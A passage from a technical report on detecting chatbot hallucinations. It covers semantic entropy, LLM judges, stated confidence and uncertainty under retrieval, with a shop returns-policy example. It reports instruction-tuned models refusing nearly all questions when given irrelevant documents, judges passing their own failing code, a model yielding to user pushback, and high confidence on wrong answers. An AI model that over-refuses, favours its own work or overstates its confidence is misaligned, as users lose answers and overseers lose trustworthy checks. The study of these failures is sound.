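
The NLI checks take little compute compared with generating the samples, because the classifier is small. In the returns example, semantic entropy needs at most 17 comparisons, because there are never more than two groups to compare with. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT needs much more compute. The GPT-3 passages averaged eight sentences, which means an average of 160 calls to a language model for each passage, on top of generating the 20 samples.

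Fewer samples are often enough. Lin and colleagues found that three gave a useful score. For the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Systems can also generate the samples together, as Li and colleagues did with nine at a time, so the customer doesn't have to wait ten times as long.

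### When the model repeats its mistake

All of these scores can miss wrong answers and flag correct ones. Sampled answers may disagree even when none of them is wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. In 2023 this question had two defensible answers, because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Such false alarms lead the shop to make some unnecessary checks.

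Missed errors are worse, because the customer gets a wrong answer with the best possible score. If the chatbot wrongly answers "30 days" in all ten samples, semantic entropy is 0, SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction and the eigenvalue score counts one meaning. Token probabilities will usually be high as well. A false passage can cause this if every sample repeats it, so adding documents may remove the disagreement between samples but leave the error.

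Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model has learned and repeats. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these repeated errors "stubborn" and treats them as a fundamental failure of methods based on disagreement. The term "confabulation" is no clearer than "hallucination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however one phrases the question, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

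Li and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the same output ten times out of ten for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. Checking whether repeated answers agree would miss at least this share, since the figure excludes hallucinations where only the wording varied.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even to a question it usually answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then placed them in a slightly different setting, such as a message in a childlike tone about a school project. Between 10 and 40% of the resulting wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held for both token probability and semantic entropy, on Mistral, Llama and Gemma models.

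Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, raised the probabilities of wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had one of 0.9 or more. The problem was no smaller in Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model than in its 9-billion-parameter one.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt will not expose an error that the prompt reliably triggers. Rephrasing the question might, since these models had the right answer under another wording, but it cannot help when the error occurs under every phrasing. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to express its answers in more varied ways, hoping that correct answers would vary only in wording while wrong ones would begin to vary in meaning. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, the AUROC of semantic entropy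 rose from 0.71 to up to 0.76. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.80. The method also cannot be used by anyone who accesses a model through a service that does not allow fine-tuning.

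## How well can a model judge its own answer?

If the shop's chatbot writes "30 days" in all ten samples, comparing them can't show whether that answer is wrong. The shop can instead ask a model whether the answer is right. This is called self-evaluation if the same model wrote the answer, while the broader term "LLM judge" covers any model used this way. The check often takes only one extra model call.

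### What the judge is asked

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a score called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and it stops just before the verdict. The program then reads the probabilities of the two options, and a common way to turn them into one number is

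$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.18, P(True) is 0.8 and the risk score is 0.2. Kang and colleagues list P(True) among the methods that need only text, but it requires token probabilities. If these are unavailable, a developer can estimate P(True) by asking the model several times and calculating the share of A answers. In a RAG system, the prompt can include the retrieved passages.

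Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. The program prompts the model to say how confident it is that the answer is correct, from 0 to 100%, and divides the reply by 100. The model can also be prompted to state its confidence in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered seven levels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 0.67.

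A rating prompt asks the judge to explain its reasons before it gives a number. The prompt printed in Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* gives the judge the context, question and answer, and asks it to rate its confidence that the answer is "a good and accurate response to the Question". It describes each point on a five-point scale and requires a brief explanation, followed by the score on the last line. If the program spreads the five ratings evenly between 0 and 1, a 4 becomes 0.75. This method also needs only the text of the judge's reply.

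G-Eval is a rating method with two additions. The developer supplies a criterion, such as accuracy, and the model first writes its own list of steps for checking it. After the model has applied the steps, the program averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \, p(s)$$

Probabilities of 0.1 for a rating of 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a weighted average score of 4.2. If the provider returns no probabilities, the program can sample the rating many times and take the average.

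Claim-by-claim checking suits longer answers. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, has a measure called faithfulness that works in two steps. A model splits the answer into short statements, using the question to make each one complete. It then decides for each statement whether the context supports it, and the score is the share of supported statements:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported statements}}{\text{number of statements}}$$

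RAGAS does not need token probabilities, but it gives every statement equal weight. An answer with nine harmless supported statements and one invented deadline therefore scores 0.9. If the model extracts no statements, the score is undefined.

### Correct or supported?

P(True) and Sardana's rating prompt test whether the answer is correct, while RAGAS and Lynx test whether the passages support it. Lynx is a judge that the company Patronus AI fine-tuned from Llama 3. Its prompt, which Sardana also prints, requires a "FAIL" for any answer that adds information beyond the document, even if the information is true.

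For the customer with opened headphones, the right replies to the two questions can differ:

| Chatbot's answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it a correct reply? |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 14 days." | Yes | Yes |
| "Unopened goods can be returned within 30 days." | Yes | No, it does not answer the question |
| "You have 14 days, and the refund goes to your card." | Half of it, so RAGAS gives 0.5 | Yes |
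| "You have 14 days", from an old page, after a cut to 7 days | Yes | No |

A careful judge can get both columns right in the first three rows, but it will miss the error in the last row unless it learned about the new policy in training. A judge that has only the passages can assess whether they support the answer, but not whether the answer is correct, even if the prompt asks about correctness.

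### Is checking easier than answering?

There is good evidence that models can recognise some facts they cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) taught eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a stated answer before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to verify better than the ability to produce when trained further on unrelated facts. One plausible reason is that verifying an answer only requires choosing between two options, while producing one requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

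This advantage is limited to facts that a model has partly learned. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts with the least web coverage. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most. If the shop's model never learned the returns policy and the search misses the page, asking the model to judge its own answer adds no knowledge of the policy.

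Models can also accept outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model trained on the old and new versions of the shop's policy might likewise approve both "14 days" and "7 days".

A model can judge its own answer better when it has the right passage, because it can read the fact instead of recalling it. But if it misread the passage when it wrote the answer, it may well misread it again.

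A model's own mistakes are also harder for it to catch than mistakes made up for a test. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model's answers may lie close to its own boundary between true and false, since they were plausible enough for the model to generate. They found that answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for errors when 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models.

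### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

Self-evaluation can rank answers about as well as sampling does, at least when there are no documents. Kang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions, school mathematics problems and claims in biographies. The table gives AUROC, with the LLaMA figure first in each cell:

| Score | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
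|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

On GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence beat semantic entropy on trivia and biographies, even though it doesn't require sampling multiple answers. Stated confidence was much worse on mathematics, where P(True) did best. With LLaMA-3 8B, semantic entropy was ahead on trivia and mathematics. The best method depends on the model and the task, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that works on trivia will work elsewhere.

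Results are worse in RAG, at least for small models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three retrieved passages per question and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model and the search method. ECE was very high, between 0.41 and 0.58.

The researchers then gave two of the models one passage with the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. Calibration was much worse than with the right passage alone, but the models still picked an answer, and their average stated confidence hardly changed. Adding two irrelevant passages instead made them more confident. If a customer's question retrieves both the old and the new policy page, a model could therefore give a wrong answer with high stated confidence. Fine-tuning the models to assess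 the passages before answering improved calibration, which suggests that training can remove some of the problem.

### Why stated confidence runs high

Instruction tuning is part of the reason P(True) can be poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six recent open models before and after instruction tuning, using multiple-choice questions without documents. The expected calibration error of P(True) rose from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B.

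Another cause is that models are more confident in an answer if the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once in the model's turn and once in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for confidence stated as a percentage and 27 for confidence stated in words. The gaps for GPT-5.2 were 8, 11 and 22 points. The open models were also asked separately about each of four options, only one of which could be right. Their confidences added up to between 198 and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as their own answers, and to between 135 and 243% when the options came from the user.

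The researchers therefore recommend putting the answer in the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence. This requires no extra resources and improved calibration for almost every model and method. They did not measure whether it helps confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. That ranking will not improve if confidence falls equally for both.

Recent large models vary widely in how well their stated confidence identifies their errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six of them answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, including 21 that were wrong. Withholding answers with a confidence below 90 would have caught none of these errors. For Anthropic's Fable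 5, the same threshold would have caught 8 of 13 errors but also withheld 18 right answers.

Those figures probably overstate the overconfidence, because the grading program rejected some correct answers over their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the harder condition, with irrelevant documents added to the folder, the six models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers graded wrong. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%, which is still a large share for a detector based on stated confidence to miss.

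*ConfidenceBench* (2026) also finds wide variation between models, in this case on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (lower is better), at 0.103, and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367, which is well above the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. High stated confidence is therefore common but not inevitable, and a team would need to check the particular model it uses.

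### Few distinct scores

A judge's scores can also be too coarse to rank answers well. Suppose a judge rates three wrong answers 2, 4 and 4, and three right answers 4, 4 and 5. Of the nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer, five are in the correct order and four are tied. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Despite this respectable AUROC, the scores offer few useful thresholds. Flagging only the answer rated 2 misses two errors, while flagging every answer rated 4 or below catches all three errors but also withholds two right answers.

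Ratings often bunch near the top. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that the average scores judges gave to different models' outputs were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, the top of the scale. Some of this is because the answers were good, but such a narrow range makes it hard to pick out the bad ones. P(True) and G-Eval's weighted average produce finer scores because they use probabilities, so they are preferable when the provider returns probabilities. Finer scores are not necessarily more accurate, and if the model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, G-Eval's average will be close to that rating.

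### Do judges favour their own text?

A judge that gives its own answers higher marks is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by using tasks that a program can grade. In one of them, twelve models wrote code and then judged, without running it, whether each piece of code would pass a series of tests. For each judge $J$ and author $G$, the researchers took the tests that the code failed and calculated the share $O(J, G)$ that the judge wrongly marked as passed. They then compared the judge's error rate on its own code with its average rate on code from unrelated models:

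$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over unrelated } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 20 for GPT-5 and slightly below 1 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to pass failing code if it had written the code itself. On a second task, checking whether text followed simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few were statistically significant.

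Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge. When they grouped code by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. This control does not rule out a shared blind spot, because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code would probably misunderstand it again when judging. Either favouritism or a blind spot would let the model's own errors past a detector that relies on self-evaluation.

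Hiding who wrote an answer may do little to reduce a model's bias toward its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Yet *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no self-preference when ten models blindly judged sets of story constraints. The constraints were chosen from a shared pool, so the sets carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had chosen the set.

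The two results are compatible if judges respond both to labels and to familiar wording. Hiding the name removes the label but not the wording. The shop could have another model rephrase each answer before judging, but that risks changing the answer's meaning.

### Would another judge do better?

Using a different model to judge the answer avoids some of these problems, but the model that wrote the answer may also have an advantage in judging it. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability to predict which questions they could answer, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

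The evidence for using a second model to assess answers is mixed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests scores computed from a second model's token probabilities, without prompting that model to judge the answer. Across 14 pairs of models in one comparison, the second model's perplexity and entropy had average AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74, while the answering model's own entropy had 0.77. Results varied widely between pairs. For answers by OLMo-7B, which was right 39% of the time, entropy from the more accurate Mistral-7B raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88, but for answers by Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate as Llama-3-8B, entropy from Llama lowered it from 0.82 to 0.63.

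Kang and colleagues also tested a method in which several models check an answer together. On GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for P(True). On trivia, it matched P(True) for GPT-4o-mini but scored well below it for LLaMA-3 8B (0.63 compared with 0.73).

A panel of judges can reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families. The vote reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and it was at least as accurate as the individual judges. However, the shop would pay for five calls per answer, and the vote would still be wrong when most of the judges make the same mistake.

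In RAG, Sardana used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers in six datasets, including GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions about financial reports. On the financial questions, the rating prompt was one of the two best detectors, even though the judge was smaller than the model that wrote the answers. On medical research questions, it did worse than Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to give ratings. A judge therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the model it judges to be useful, but its performance depends on the subject.

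### Do better models make better judges?

Supporters of LLM judges reply that these weaknesses will shrink as models improve. Sardana argues similarly that a prompt can run on any new model, whereas a detector trained on older models' errors may miss new kinds of error. Early evidence favoured this view. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at self-evaluation in almost all cases, and that accepting only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy more for larger models.

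GPT-5 was 97% accurate on code tests, compared with 46% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Two models in *ConfidenceBench* had better Brier scores than the human tester. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong, while the smaller Llama-4-Scout showed the opposite pattern. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give way when a user told it its answer was wrong, so a follow-up question phrased as a challenge can change its verdict on its own answer.

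Newer models are not reliably better on every measure, as GPT-5.6-sol's uniform confidence shows. Errors are also harder to find in answers from a better model. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger judges were generally better, but that the benefit depended on the problem and on the model that generated the answer. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o offered little or no advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved the results much. A good judge helped more when the generator was weaker. Filtering answers with GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B.

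If the shop upgrades its chatbot and uses the same new model as the judge, the chatbot will probably give fewer wrong answers. It is much less certain that the judge will catch a larger share of those that remain. The shop can find out only by testing the judge on a fresh set of the new model's answers that people have labelled.

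## Why does an uncertainty score change its meaning when documents are added?

Researchers designed most uncertainty scores for models that answer from memory. In RAG, the retrieved passages change the model's token probabilities, which can lower the uncertainty score without making the answer more likely to be right. A threshold chosen without documents may therefore let wrong answers through once the system retrieves passages.

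### Lower uncertainty, even from an irrelevant passage

Soudani and colleagues measured the effect on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model the same questions with no passage, with a random passage, with passages from three ordinary search methods, and with a passage chosen because it covers the answer. They sampled ten answers to each question. The figures below are averages for PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure people and things.

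| Model and score | No passage | Random passage | Passages from Contriever, a search model | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Llama2-chat, eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

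(Semantic entropy can exceed 2.30 here, despite the ten samples, because the formula uses token probabilities instead of shares of samples.)

Adding any of the passages lowered every uncertainty score. For Mistral, the eigenvalue score fell from about four meanings to about one whether the passage was right or random, so a detector using that score could not have distinguished the two cases.

Part of the fall may come from the prompts. The prompt with a passage limited the answer to ten tokens, while the prompt without one set no limit. Short answers can differ in fewer ways. This weakens the comparison with the first column, but not the comparison between random and right passages, which used the same prompt.

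Adding a passage can also raise an uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, a random passage raised Llama2-chat's predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 and Mistral's from 0.96 to 1.08, although the eigenvalue scores still fell.

On PopQA, Llama2-chat's predictive entropy hardly moved when it kept its answer despite the random passage (0.90 before, 0.91 after). The fall in the average over all questions must therefore have come from questions where the model changed its answer. Entropy was lower for the new answers than for the old ones, although the passage had nothing to do with the question. Some of the new answers may have been refusals. If a model replies ten times that the document doesn't mention the subject, the samples agree and uncertainty is low.

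Newer models often refuse to answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma3-27B random documents with TriviaQA questions. The instruction-tuned version declined to answer about 98% of the time, even on questions it had answered correctly without documents. The base version still got 89% of those questions right. A recent chat model may therefore be much less likely than Llama2-chat to give a confident wrong answer because of a random passage, but it also refuses questions it could have answered.

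However, a search program seldom returns random text. It more often finds a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer, such as a page about the shop's delivery times when the customer asked about returns. With such passages, the same Gemma model declined to answer less often and gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it could answer without documents and 25% of the others. Joren and colleagues had already found that an earlier 27-billion-parameter Gemma model struggled to avoid hallucinating when its context was insufficient.

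Even a relevant document can raise a model's certainty more than its accuracy. Yeh and Li found that models usually gave their answers a higher likelihood with a relevant document than without one. But on questions that Gemma3-27B could not answer unaided, it was still wrong 28% of the time even with a relevant document. They also compared the model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the document. Relevant documents changed this state surprisingly little, and Yeh and Li conclude that such documents mostly confirm knowledge already stored in the model's parameters.

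### Five rules for a score that takes passages into account

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms, or rules, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a passage. Most of their examples use the question of which stadium is Manchester United's home. The last column shows how Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy changed on PopQA. The tests of the first four rules used passages from Contriever, and the test of the fifth used a random passage.

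| Situation | Example | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same and the passage supports it | "Old Trafford" both times, and the passage names Old Trafford | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| The answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it | "Wembley" both times, although the passage names Old Trafford | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| The model switches to the answer that the passage supports | "Wembley", then "Old Trafford" | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
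| The model switches away from the answer that the passage supports | "Old Trafford", then "Wembley" | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| The answer stays the same and the passage is unrelated | "Charles Darwin" both times for the author of *The Origin of Species*, with a passage on another subject | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

Semantic entropy fell in all four situations with retrieved passages, so it satisfied the two rules that require a fall but broke the two that require a rise. The other scores mostly did the same. One exception was predictive entropy on TriviaQA, which correctly rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when Llama2-chat switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Results for unrelated passages varied with the model and dataset, and no score satisfied all five rules throughout.

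For these figures, Soudani and colleagues treated correct answers as supported by the passage and incorrect answers as contradicted by it. They repeated the test using an NLI classifier to compare each answer with the passage, and the same two rules failed.

The rules assume that the passage is true and that the context does not contradict itself about the question. The shop's outdated page violates the first assumption. Suppose the model has learned the new 7-day limit, but the search returns the old page, which gives 14 days. If the model still answers "7 days", the rules require its uncertainty to rise, although the answer is right. If it switches to the wrong answer, "14 days", they require its uncertainty to fall.

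Real models often become more confident when a passage misleads them. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports similar increases in confidence for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 when all the retrieved text was misleading. When only part of the text was misleading, confidence still rose, and it rose more for GPT-4o than for LLaMA-3.1. Liu and colleagues found that self-contradictory contexts, which break the second assumption, harmed the calibration of stated confidence more than the other kinds of noise they tested.

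The rules are also hard to use as a test of detectors, because they compare two answers to the same question, one with retrieval and one without. A detector in a RAG system has to rank answers to different questions, all written with passages. If uncertainty fell for every answer but fell further for the right ones, the score would break two of the rules and could still rank the answers perfectly. Semantic entropy partly follows this pattern on PopQA. After retrieval, the wrong answers in the table average about 3.4 and the right ones about 3.1, and its AUROC is 0.64, which is weak but better than chance. The rules are more useful for explaining why a threshold set without documents fails once they are added.

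### Adjusting the score by what the passage supports

Soudani and colleagues use the rules to design a correction that works with any existing score. The system generates one answer without retrieval, $a_0$, and one with it, $a_1$. It then multiplies the uncertainty score $U$ by a factor that depends on three comparisons:

$$U_{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\, U, \qquad \alpha = k_1\, E(a_0, a_1) + k_2\, S(r, x, a_0) + k_3\, S(r, x, a_1)$$

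$E$ is the probability, according to an NLI classifier, that the two answers agree. $S$ measures how well the passages $r$ support an answer to the question $x$. In the most successful version, $S$ comes from MiniCheck, which returns a support score between 0 and 1. Using 300 questions with known answers from each dataset, the researchers searched for weights that would satisfy the rules and raise AUROC. For MiniCheck, they chose $k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$.

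Suppose the shop's chatbot says "30 days" without documents and "14 days" with the policy page, and its samples have a semantic entropy of 0.61. MiniCheck gives "14 days" a support score of 0.95 and "30 days" a score of 0.05, and the two answers do not agree at all. $\alpha$ is then 0.86, the multiplier is 0.34, and the uncertainty drops to 0.21. If the chatbot still says "30 days" with the page, $\alpha$ is 0.10, the multiplier is 1.10, and the uncertainty rises to 0.67. Unlike plain semantic entropy, the adjusted score depends on which answer the customer receives.

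The correction usually improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy before and after, with passages from Contriever:

| Model | NQ-open (questions typed into Google) | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
| Mistral | 0.657 → 0.697 | 0.788 → 0.777 | 0.685 → 0.701 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of support measure. With Llama2-chat on NQ-open, using an ordinary NLI classifier instead of MiniCheck raised AUROC only to 0.698. A third version, which compared the model's token probabilities with and without the passage, lowered AUROC slightly, to 0.671.

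Soudani and colleagues take these gains as evidence for their rules, but the details suggest another explanation. With Llama2-chat on NQ-open, when the model repeated a wrong answer, semantic entropy rose as the rules require in 34% of cases before the correction and 33% after it, although AUROC had gone up by 8 points. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, semantic entropy met the rules in 36% of cases before the correction and 47% after it.

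When the model repeats an answer that the passage contradicts, the multiplier is at most 1.15, which is too small to undo the typical fall in the uncertainty score. On PopQA, the average score for such answers fell from 4.10 to 3.38, and multiplying by 1.15 raises it only to 3.89. Whether the passage supports the final answer, as judged by MiniCheck, carries 90% of the weight in $\alpha$, so the gain in AUROC probably comes mostly from MiniCheck. Soudani and colleagues compare the adjusted scores with the raw ones but not with MiniCheck alone, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty score adds.

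Multiplication also cannot raise a semantic entropy of 0, however strongly the policy page contradicts the answer. The eigenvalue score avoids this problem because its lowest value is 1.

### Planted errors, and errors that arise by themselves

Soudani and colleagues tested two models from 2023 and 2024 on short answers. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) examines how the amount of retrieved evidence affects perplexity in four somewhat newer models, Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The questions come from SQuAD and HotpotQA, and those from HotpotQA require facts from more than one article. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved context does not support it, even if the answer is true.

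Their first experiment used planted errors. Each model wrote faithful answers from the passages and was then prompted to write versions with one small unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number, a relation between two facts that the passages do not connect, or an added detail. A language model judge checked that each change was unsupported.

The researchers then matched faithful and altered answers by word count. This matters because length alone can predict hallucination, as Agnimo and colleagues found on RAGTruth. After matching, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. Perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91 across all eight combinations of model and dataset, each with 746 to 2,208 answers. The best detector that did not use uncertainty reached 0.68 to 0.84. It was chosen for each combination from an NLI classifier, a text-similarity measure and a trained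 hallucination detector. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight.

Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well perplexity detects real hallucinations. The model wrote the altered detail only because the prompt required a change, and the researchers then measured its probability given the question and passages. That probability is likely to be low because the model would not otherwise have generated the detail, whereas it generates real hallucinations without being told to change anything.

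To test perplexity on real hallucinations, Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let them answer normally. They generated 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset they examined. In two combinations, perplexity did much worse than chance because unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.40) and to 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD (0.07 to 0.40).

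In one of two common patterns the researchers found, the passage lacked the deciding fact and the model filled in a plausible answer from its parametric knowledge. A familiar fact has low perplexity whether it came from the passage or from training. Suppose the shop's search returns only a page about delivery, and the chatbot answers that customers have 30 days to return an item because many shops in its training data allow 30 days. Every token may have a high probability even though no passage supports the answer. A faithful answer that copies an unusual detail from a page, such as a returns code, can easily have a higher perplexity.

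In the other pattern, the model said that it could not answer but repeated names that appeared in the question and not in the passage. The judge could label such a reply unsupported, although it gives the user no false information. Refusals also tend to follow fixed wording, which makes them highly predictable. Some of the reversal may therefore come from how the judge labelled refusals rather than from confident errors.

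Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 would raise its AUROC to 0.8. But when to reverse them depends on whether the passages contain the answer, which is part of what the detector is meant to determine.

A second passage was enough to restore the usual direction:

| AUROC of perplexity | 1 passage | 2 passages | 3 passages | 4 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.285 | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.825 |
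| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 0.200 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.827 |

The share of unsupported answers fell at the same time, from 71% to 30% for Gemma and from 93% to 43% for Qwen. When the researchers repeated the one-passage test with five random samples, perplexity tended to do worse where more answers were unsupported (rank correlation −0.81). They don't recommend simply retrieving more passages, since extra ones can distract the model. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.63 with two passages and 0.62 with four.

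These numbers are less certain than the planted-error results. Only seven of Qwen's 100 one-passage answers were supported, so the AUROC of 0.200 depends on how those seven ranked against the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval is below 0.5, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The labels also came from a language model. A second model agreed with 99.8% of them for one passage and 94% for two to four, which shows that the labels are consistent, but people might not agree with them.

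Ansari and Agrahari also tested perplexity against human labels on 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth. Its average AUROC was only 0.584, ranging from 0.515 with Gemma-3-4B to 0.615 with Qwen2.5-14B. Other models had generated the RAGTruth answers, so this test measures how predictable one model's text is under another model's probabilities. Manakul and colleagues had found that substituting another model's probabilities often works poorly, and perplexity might have done better with probabilities from the models that generated the answers. Even so, the drop from above 0.8 is large, and is a good reason not to rely on results from planted errors when choosing a detector.

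### Adding the distance between answer and passages

Ansari and Agrahari tried to make the score more robust by adding a feature they call semantic drift. A small embedding model $E$ turns the answer $a$ and the context $C$ into vectors, and drift is the distance between them:

$$\text{Drift}(a, C) = \lVert E(a) - E(C) \rVert_2$$

An answer about 30-day returns should be further from a page about delivery than from a page about returns. But "14 days" and "30 days" will have similar vectors because they are about the same subject, so drift is a poor way to catch a single wrong number. Drift was the strongest feature in the two one-passage cases where perplexity reversed, but its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.519, close to chance.

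The combined score is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its features are drift, perplexity, the mean token probability and the lowest token probability. On the planted errors, it ranked answers no better than perplexity alone (average AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.87).

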